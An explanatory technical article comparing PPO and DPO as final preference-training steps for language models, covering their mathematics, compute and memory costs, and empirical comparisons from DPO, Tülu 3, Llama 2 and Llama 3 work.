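# DPO or PPO as the last step of post-training: which does better on the same preference data

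## How PPO and DPO learn from preference data

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both train a language model on preferences, which are judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers apply them near the end of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes responses during training, a second network scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DPO trains the model directly on the recorded judgements, with a loss much like that of a yes-or-no classifier, so it needs no new responses or scoring network. OpenAI's InstructGPT used PPO in 2022. DPO appeared in May 2023 and soon replaced PPO in many pipelines, including the one for Meta's Llama 3. Although both methods pursue the same mathematical objective, researchers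 have disagreed since then about which produces the better model from the same judgements.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. PPO and DPO usually start from a model that has gone through supervised finetuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example responses. Both use a frozen copy of this starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to discourage the policy from moving far from it during training.

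### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen, $y_w$) and one worse (rejected, $y_l$). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology, a short explanation and a new date. The rejected one tells the student to say they're busy and let the professor deal with it. The label records which response is better but, in most datasets, not by how much.

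Turning such labels into something a network can learn takes an assumption about where they come from. Nearly everyone in this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

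If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues show that exactly these probabilities result if a judge perceives each response's true reward plus random noise that follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

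The PPO route fits this hidden reward explicitly. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model whose output layer returns one number in place of next-token probabilities. Its training minimises

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. Reward models are far from perfect judges. For Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, reported that their helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of Meta's held-out helpfulness pairs. Agreement reached 80.7% where the annotator had called the winner significantly better and only 54.7% where the difference was negligible. Some of that shortfall must be noise in the labels, which DPO has to live with as well.

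### The shared objective

With a reward in hand, the obvious next move is to make the policy's responses score as high as possible. Done without restraint, this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a policy under pressure to score well will drift towards text that the reward model overrates. The objective therefore carries a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

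The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the same responses. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

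Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise this directly, because the policy samples discrete tokens and gradients cannot pass through the sampling step. PPO and DPO avoid this problem in different ways.

### PPO, step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When PPO is applied to language, each token is an action and the text so far is the state. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), Shen, Luo and colleagues count four networks in this version. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them once they are finished, and the reference model supplies the KL penalty. The value network, or critic, uses the unfinished response to predict the reward still to come. Training updates the policy and the value network, while the reward and reference models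 stay frozen.

At the start of each iteration, the current policy generates one response to every prompt in a batch, and the training program records the probability of every token.

Scoring comes next. The reward model gives one number for the complete response, but PPO adjusts individual tokens, so the score has to land somewhere. By convention it lands on the last token, while every token, the last included, pays its share of the KL penalty:

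$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a close reproduction of an early summarisation experiment, shows one such sequence. The end-of-text token has the reward model's score of 4.50, and all the other entries are KL penalties.

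A lump of reward at the end does not reveal which tokens earned it. The advantage estimate spreads the credit backwards. For each token, the training program compares the value network's prediction before and after:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose the value network expects 3.0 before a certain token and 3.4 after it. Leaving the KL penalty aside, that token improved the outlook by 0.4. The advantage $A_t$ is a weighted sum of this $\delta_t$ and the later ones,

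$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how far to trust the value network. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate change counts, which gives a steady signal but inherits every error of the value network. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum becomes the reward that actually followed minus the prediction, which removes the value network's bias and brings in a lot of noise. (A full statement has a second discount factor, which for text is normally 1.) Since so much depends on these predictions, the starting point of the value network matters. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), InstructGPT set the standard of starting it from the reward model, though some developers begin with the SFT model and a fresh output layer.

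Then comes the update. Tokens with positive advantage should become more probable and those with negative advantage less so, but a single batch of noisy estimates does not justify a big jump. PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling time and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time, PPO's objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.12 for a good token or falls below 0.08 for a bad one. This clipping lets PPO take several gradient steps on one batch of responses before discarding it and sampling again. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with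 neither clipping nor a penalty.

PPO compares the policy with two older models, which are easy to confuse. Clipping compares it with a recent version of itself, which changes at every iteration. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which normally stays fixed throughout training. *Back to Basics* (2024) distinguishes the two models in its notation. Clipping alone would let the policy move any distance from the reference model in small steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives over-optimisation of the reward model as the reason for its per-token KL penalty.

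### DPO: solving the objective on paper

Rafailov and colleagues began from an older result: the shared objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, writes out every line of the algebra; the core of it is short. Define, for each prompt,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

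$Z(x)$, the partition function, is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by an exponential of its reward and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

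For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards 0 and 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.36 and 0.64, so the second response becomes the more likely one. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty dominates and the probabilities barely change, to 0.58 and 0.42.

For a real language model nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are more than $10^{500}$ responses of a hundred tokens. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

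$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

A response's reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the optimal policy and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the toy case at $\beta = 0.1$, these scaled log-ratios are −0.052 and 0.048. Their difference is 0.1, which equals the gap between the original rewards, although neither value matches the original reward itself.

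The gap is all that Bradley-Terry needs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. What remains has no partition function and no separate reward model. Now put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for its log-ratio on a response $y$. The reward model's own loss then becomes the DPO loss:

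$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

DPO still fits a reward to the preferences, but it defines that reward in terms of the policy's probabilities. The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss on a preference pair starts at $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, because the policy equals the reference model and both log-ratios are 0. If training then raises the log-ratio of the chosen response to +2 and lowers that of the rejected response to −3, the margin inside the sigmoid becomes $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$. A reward model that scored the chosen response half a point higher than the rejected one would have the same loss on this pair.

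Log-ratios of +2 and −3 mean that the policy is about seven times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response and one twentieth as likely to produce the rejected one. Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so in a response of 200 tokens, +2 means that each token became about 1% more probable on average. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen response would then be less likely than under the reference model.

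The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight that grows as the implicit reward favors the rejected response more. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training, has dropped to 0.38 in the worked pair, and approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks backwards by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight can cause the model to degenerate.

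Each DPO training step requires only the log-probabilities of two existing responses under the policy and the reference model. The training program can compute the reference model's values once, in advance, as Lambert notes, which is one of several reasons DPO takes less compute than PPO. DPO is an offline method because it trains only on responses collected beforehand, while PPO is online because it samples responses from the current policy during training.

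The source of the responses therefore matters in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues say the pairs should ideally be sampled from the reference model. If a public dataset was written by an unknown model, they advise first finetuning on the chosen responses and using the finetuned model as the reference, to bring it closer to the data.

$\beta$ has the same role in both methods, but its values can't be compared directly if the PPO implementation rescales the rewards, as many do. Touvron and colleagues whitened their scores (shifted and scaled them to a standard range), then used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for their two smaller models and 0.005 for their two larger ones. Comparing these values with the 0.1 of the worked pair is therefore little help in judging which training run kept its policy closer to the reference model.

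### The pipeline that DPO entered

Large training projects usually run PPO or DPO more than once, on a set of preference pairs that changes between runs. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 just before DPO spread, is a well-documented example.

Touvron and colleagues began finetuning with 27,540 example responses. They then collected preference data in weekly batches, about 1.4 million comparisons in total. For each comparison, annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different variants of the model and picked one. After enough new batches, the researchers retrained their two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained a new version of the chat model, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They kept collecting labels because the chat model's responses changed as it improved, and a reward model quickly loses accuracy on kinds of responses it was not trained on.

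Up to RLHF-V4, rejection sampling was the only method used after SFT. The latest model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the next model is trained on the highest-scoring one, as in SFT. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated responses, and the smaller models were trained on the ones selected from it. At first, each version was trained only on samples from the version before it, which made RLHF-V3 worse than its predecessors at composing rhyming lines. Later rounds added the best samples from all earlier versions. The team reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

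After RLHF-V4, the team ran both methods in sequence, applying PPO to the checkpoint that rejection sampling had produced. Rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt, all from the policy as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO draws one response per prompt from the policy as of the latest update. The team ran PPO with a batch of 512 responses and a clipping range of 0.2 for 200 to 400 iterations, so each model trained on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses that no annotator had seen.

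DPO became the last step in this kind of loop. Lambert recounts a pause after its publication while people worked out suitable data and settings, especially surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β used DPO in October 2023, followed by Tülu 2, Nemotron 4 340B and Llama 3. Llama 3 kept rejection sampling and used DPO where Llama 2 had used PPO. The mathematics doesn't limit DPO to a single pass, and iterated DPO repeats it in rounds, each on pairs sampled from a recent version of the model and labeled by people or a reward model.

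### Three meanings of "the same data"

A claim that one method beats the other "on the same data" may refer to any of three arrangements.

A strict comparison gives both methods the same labelled pairs and no other outside data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this for five datasets in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO directly on the pairs, trained a reward model on those same pairs, and ran PPO against that reward model with prompts from the same dataset. PPO also generated responses during training, but these added only text and computation, not new preference judgements, because the reward model's scores were based entirely on the labelled pairs and its pretrained network. That pretrained network can still give PPO an advantage. In a further experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against a 70-billion-parameter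 reward model. The pairs were the same, but the larger network contained knowledge that the DPO model had no access to. A clean comparison therefore also requires a reward model the same size as the policy.

A looser comparison adds unlabelled prompts to the preference data. PPO can use any prompt because it generates a response and the reward model scores it, whereas plain DPO can't use a prompt without a preference pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists this among PPO's advantages. The extra prompts help only under some conditions. Ivison and colleagues tested them on models of the Llama 2 generation. When they ran PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 46% after SFT to 62%. Their weaker reward model did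 worse on prompts from outside its training set than on those from within it, and a broader mix of prompts with more mathematics and code brought no overall gain.

The third arrangement fixes the annotation budget but spreads it over several rounds. A developer who can afford 100,000 labels might spend them all on responses from the SFT model, or buy 20,000 at a time and label the newest model's responses in each round. The number of labels is the same, but most of the pairs are different, and the later ones show mistakes that the model still makes. Meta collected the labels for Llama 2 in rounds like this. A result under a fixed budget can be what a developer needs to know, but it reflects the whole pipeline, including how the labels were collected.

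A comparison of PPO and DPO is a strict test of the algorithms only if both learn from the same labelled pairs. If PPO does better with 20,000 additional mathematics prompts, the extra prompts may be the reason. Similarly, iterated DPO on fresh pairs may beat PPO with a reward model trained on old pairs because its data is newer.

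## Evidence that DPO matches or beats PPO

DPO and PPO optimize the same objective, but DPO fits the policy to the preferences in one step, while PPO works from noisy estimates of how to raise the reward. Rafailov and colleagues trace part of PPO's instability to the term $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting this term from the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but if it isn't subtracted, the gradient estimates can vary so much that training becomes unstable. PPO relies on the value network to approximate the term, while in DPO it cancels. Their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, tested whether DPO gives better results in practice.

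### A task with a known reward

The most tightly controlled of these experiments used film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters, was given the first two to eight tokens of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier defined the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each method did. After SFT, the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The researchers used the classifier's scores to label the six possible pairs in each set of four, which gave 150,000 preference pairs. DPO trained on these pairs, and PPO trained against a reward model fitted to them. The researchers also ran PPO with the classifier's own score as the reward, which gave it better information than the pairs contain.

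A policy can gain reward by drifting far from the reference model, so a high reward alone would prove little. Rafailov and colleagues varied the setting that limits drift, with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and a target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO. They measured reward and divergence every 100 steps across 22 runs, including those for other baselines. DPO had a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the true reward.

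That last result is the most informative, because an inaccurate reward model can't explain it. The optimal policies for different values of $\beta$ give the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence. If DPO achieved more reward at the same divergence, PPO must have fallen short of that optimum. Besides running PPO with a public library's settings, the researchers tried to improve it in their own version, which used normalised rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024 responses.

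However, the task suited DPO unusually well. Unlike with human preferences over long answers, the pairs came from the reference model itself, the classifier's labels contained no noise, and a single score captured everything the policy had to learn.

### Summaries and dialogue

The second experiment used human labels. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model already finetuned on human-written summaries, summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. OpenAI researchers had collected the preference pairs earlier, on summaries from a different but similarly trained model. GPT-4 compared each new summary with the human-written one for the same post.

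Rafailov and colleagues repeated the comparison at several sampling temperatures. At temperature 0 a model always picks its most probable next token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. DPO won about 61% of comparisons at temperature 0, where PPO also did best, with 57%. At high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO lost much less. DPO's best win rate also exceeded that of best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the SFT model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Further finetuning on the chosen summaries alone did not significantly improve results, so most of DPO's gain must have come from the contrast with the rejected ones.

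Both methods had handicaps in this comparison. Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$, and PPO also trained on unlabelled Reddit prompts that DPO did not use. However, they describe searching over PPO's settings for the sentiment task but not for summarisation. Better tuning could overturn a four-point lead, and Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues later found PPO ahead in their own experiments.

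Because DPO trains only on recorded pairs, its policy may generalise badly to new kinds of prompt. To test this, the researchers had the two Reddit-trained policies summarise news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO's. DPO thus kept its lead over PPO on unfamiliar text, though both policies usually lost to the reference.

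The dialogue experiment is good evidence that DPO works on dialogue, but it is a much weaker comparison with PPO because it contains no competent PPO run. It used Pythia-2.8B and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. No SFT model was available, so the researchers first finetuned Pythia on the chosen responses. For PPO, they took a publicly released model trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it outperformed the base Pythia-2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for PPO instead. According to GPT-4, DPO did better than the dataset's chosen responses and matched or beat the best of 128 samples.

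### How far to trust the GPT-4 judge

Most of these win rates depend on GPT-4's judgement, so Rafailov and colleagues asked human volunteers to compare some of the Reddit summaries. Each comparison paired a summary from one method with one from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the concise prompt asked which did so without including unnecessary detail.

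| Method compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 47% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 17% | 12% | 13% |

PPO wins when GPT-4 judges with the simple prompt, and DPO wins with the concise one. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, and because GPT-4 with the simple prompt rated long, repetitive summaries more highly than people did. That is a fair reason, but DPO's four-point lead is still smaller than the seven-point shift caused by rewording the prompt.

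The human result is better evidence, and it favours DPO by a modest margin, based on 272 judgements. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% would run from about 52% to 64%. Most summaries went to two judges, so the real interval is somewhat wider. When comparing DPO with PPO, two people agreed 65% of the time, and GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with a person 67% of the time. On the much easier comparison with PPO at temperature 1, two people agreed 87% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time. GPT-4 was about as reliable as another human judge, but human judges often disagreed on which of two good summaries was better.

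GPT-4 made more obvious mistakes on dialogue. For a prompt to add 7 and 2, the dataset's chosen response was "11", while the DPO model answered nine and added a rambling explanation of an invented arithmetic method. GPT-4 picked "11" and labeled it correct.

### The Tülu 3 ablation

*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training project built on Meta's Llama 3.1, compared preference-training methods twice. The first comparison started from an early SFT checkpoint and used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four responses to each from a pool of other models. For PPO, the team trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and reused its prompts. They took the PPO settings from Ivison and colleagues because those settings had already done well against DPO elsewhere.

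The team also tried two variants of DPO. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\, h_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\, h_\theta(y_l)\right)$$

Plain DPO sums the log-ratio over tokens, so a long response can have a large log-ratio just because of its length. The normalised version uses the average per token, which helps counter the common bias towards long answers. Its $\beta$ values look much larger because of this averaging. For two responses of 50 tokens, $\beta = 5$ here has the same effect as $\beta = 0.1$ in plain DPO. The other variant, SimPO, also normalises for length but drops the reference model.

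| Method | Runs | Average benchmark score of each run |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

Plain DPO and PPO scored about the same, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint. Its best score, 57.3, is 1.8 points above the better PPO run, but the team tried six settings for it and only two for PPO. The six runs average 54.1, below the PPO average of 55.0. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, training for three passes over the data instead of one lowered that best score by 3.9 points, to 53.4. Given this variation, differences of about a point between methods don't mean much, especially as the table has no repeated runs with different random seeds.

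The second comparison, run later in development, was more careful. The team fixed one preference mix, trained a reward model on it, and ran PPO on the same prompts. They tried four KL weights and two learning-rate schedules, with 300,000 sampled responses per run, but trained the reward model only once and did not tune it. PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's. PPO training took about 28 hours on two nodes (multi-GPU servers), while DPO training took about 4 hours on one node.

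The result supports the claim that DPO roughly matches PPO with much less compute. It doesn't establish that DPO's best achievable score is higher, and the Tülu 3 team thought more tuning or compute might well raise PPO's score. They chose DPO for preference training because it was more efficient. Meta said it preferred DPO for Llama 3 because it needed less compute and gave better results.

### Where the extra cost of PPO comes from

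PPO also needs more memory than DPO because it uses four networks instead of two. Trained networks take up far more memory than frozen ones. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy of the weight and the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. If each network has 8 billion parameters, the totals are as follows.

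| Network | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (trained) | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| Value network (trained) | 128 GB | – |
| Reference model (frozen) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model (frozen) | 16 GB | – |
| Total | 288 GB | 144 GB |

These figures exclude the memory for intermediate results and text generation. The value network accounts for most of the difference. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) cite newer reinforcement learning methods, such as GRPO and RLOO, that estimate advantages without a value network. Switching from PPO to one of these methods removes most of the memory gap and keeps training online.

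DPO can save a little more memory if the training program stores the reference model's log-probabilities and then unloads that model. Lambert puts the saving at 50% of peak memory. On the count above it would be only 16 of 144 GB, so saving half seems to require a setup where gradients and optimiser states use little memory. The Tülu 3 team used this technique and also processed the chosen and rejected responses separately. Peak memory fell, and training losses stayed nearly identical.

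PPO also uses more computation than DPO. If a forward pass through a network is one unit, a backward pass takes about two, so a full training step on a response takes about three. For each response, PPO uses one unit for generation, three to run the reward, reference and value networks, and six to train the policy and value networks, for a total of ten. DPO uses three units to train the policy and one to run the reference model, for a total of four. By this count, PPO uses only 2.5 times as much computation per response.

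The measured gap was much larger. In the second Tülu 3 comparison, PPO used 56 node-hours, 14 times as many as DPO's 4. The number of responses processed may explain some of the gap, but the main cause is probably generation. A GPU can train on all the tokens of a recorded response in parallel, but it has to generate tokens one at a time and read the network's weights from memory for each one, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. The Tülu 3 team describes generation as a frequent bottleneck.

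Its solution also shows how much engineering PPO takes. The team reserved some GPUs for generation with specialised software and ran generation and training at the same time, so that neither group of GPUs had to wait. As a result, the policy always trained on slightly outdated responses. They switched off dropout (randomly disabling parts of the network during training), because otherwise a token's probability could change between sampling and training and disrupt PPO's clipping. They also subtracted 10 points from the score of any response that reached the length limit before it ended. DPO needs none of this, and Rafailov and colleagues print its loss function in about a dozen lines of code.

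PPO also requires training a reward model. Tülu 3's final 8-billion-parameter reward model took 9 hours to train on 8 GPUs, nearly as long as the 10 hours its final DPO model of the same size took on the same number of GPUs. A developer who changes the preference data has to retrain the reward model before using PPO to test whether the change helped. Reward models are also hard to judge in advance, since a high score on a reward-model benchmark doesn't reliably lead to a better policy.

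Lambert considers this speed of experimentation DPO's main practical advantage. He concludes from the controlled studies that DPO is "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but he thinks data often matters far more than the algorithm, and DPO allows many more experiments with data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, compares preference datasets using only DPO, because PPO would have added reward models and compute-intensive generation to every test. Choices like this explain much of DPO's popularity, but they don't show that it produces better final models.

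### Equal data or equal compute

Comparisons on equal data don't account for the 14-fold difference in compute. With the compute for one PPO run, the Tülu 3 team could have trained 14 DPO models. The six length-normalised DPO runs in the earlier ablation would have used 24 node-hours at the later comparison's rate, less than half of one PPO run. Giving DPO more runs than PPO may look unfair, but it looks quite reasonable when the methods are compared by compute.

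A developer could also use the compute that DPO saves over PPO to train a larger model. Tülu 3's final DPO training took 80 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,216 for the 70-billion-parameter one, about 15 times as many. Their average scores after DPO were 64.4 and 75.9. No comparison between PPO and DPO at a fixed model size has shown a gap of that order on a broad set of benchmarks. However, this option is rarely realistic, because the larger model also takes more compute for supervised fine-tuning and for serving every user afterwards.

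Using the extra compute on the same pairs would help little. Three passes over UltraFeedback gave a lower score than one. Tülu 3 also found that recombining UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt into up to 383,000 pairs gave no average improvement over the original 64,000. New prompts did help, but they need new labels, so the preference data is no longer fixed. PPO can use additional compute without new labels, as long as the reward model remains accurate on the responses PPO samples.

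None of these experiments held compute equal. A proper test would plot each method's score against total GPU-hours, including reward-model training and hyperparameter search. DPO would probably lead at small compute budgets, where PPO may not complete a run. At large compute budgets with a fixed set of preference pairs, DPO would level off early, and the outcome would depend on how much PPO could still gain from its reward model.

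### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence for DPO is thin. There seems to be no controlled comparison from these two years that shows DPO matching or beating PPO on identical pairs, with scores for both. The closest is a remark in the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on an 11-billion-parameter Polish language model. The developers trained a Polish reward model on preference data and ran PPO against it, but saw no improvement over DPO. They settled on DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises any drop in the chosen response's probability below its level under the reference model.

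The report gives no scores for the PPO run, doesn't describe how it was tuned, and doesn't establish that both methods learned from the same pairs. The DPO dataset, of more than 72,000 examples, had been filtered with a reward model to keep pairs with a suitable gap in quality, so DPO may have benefited indirectly from a reward model too. The report is still some evidence, because the team tried both methods and had no obvious stake in the outcome.

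*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a larger and better-documented comparison, but its main results include no PPO model. For online reinforcement learning, it uses SGRPO, a version of GRPO, which replaces the value network with the relative scores of several responses to the same prompt. All models came from the Qwen 2.5 family. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, DPO scored 34.0% and SGRPO 32.5% with 0.5 billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, SGRPO led by 58.0% to 49.1%. At 7 billion, DPO improved the starting model's score from 75.8% to 83.9%, but there is no SGRPO result at that size.

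The nine-point lead at 1.5 billion parameters is evidence against DPO, but it did not carry over to the harder competition problems in MATH, where the five methods Li tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. Formatting may also explain some of the differences on GSM8K. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when the marking program accepted answers in other formats.

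Li's results also suggest caution about any ranking from a single model size, since SimPO was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Li raises this limitation about *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarked 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs at one scale. It also applies to Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, which used one model for each task.

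Recent evidence for DPO is clearer on repeatability. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares how training changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B across three random seeds. The researchers trained one model towards helpfulness and another away from it, then used the two to compute a direction in the space of weights. The average cosine similarity between seeds, where 1 means the directions are identical, was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. The researchers suspect that PPO is sensitive to noise in the reward. Some variation is also expected because PPO trains on newly sampled responses in each run, while DPO trains on the same pairs. Different weights can produce equally good behaviour, and the PPO version balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better, although it tended to be overcautious. Still, a single PPO run tells a developer less about a dataset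 or setting than a single DPO run does, so PPO, already the more expensive method, also needs repeated runs.

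## How Llama 3 ended each training round with DPO

Meta's Llama 3 models are the most prominent to finish their post-training with DPO, although the first of them also went through PPO. In April 2024 Meta released models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta (2024) described their post-training as a combination of SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO, and credited PPO and DPO together with large gains in reasoning and coding. In July it released Llama 3.1, which added a model with 405 billion parameters, and by then it had removed PPO from post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes the new method and calls the July models simply Llama 3.

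### One round, from annotation to averaging

The team ran six rounds with the same steps. In each round, annotators first held conversations with the models, comparing two responses at every turn. The responses came from different models, which could differ in their training data or recipe. Annotators marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve it by editing it directly or prompting the model for a revision, so some prompts ended up with three ranked responses: edited, chosen and rejected.

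Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training, explained the editing step on the podcast Latent Space. He said that if both responses contain broken code, a preference between them teaches the model little, while a corrected version gives it a target. He said the labels also gave the team a win rate for each new version, because one response came from the old model and the other from the new.

The preference data had a different make-up from the SFT data:

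| Category | Share of preference comparisons | Turns per dialogue (preferences) | Tokens per response (preferences) | Share of SFT examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 271 | 52.7% |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 463 | 14.9% |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 130 | 21.2% |
| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 421 | 3.0% |
| Exam-like questions | – | – | – | 8.1% |
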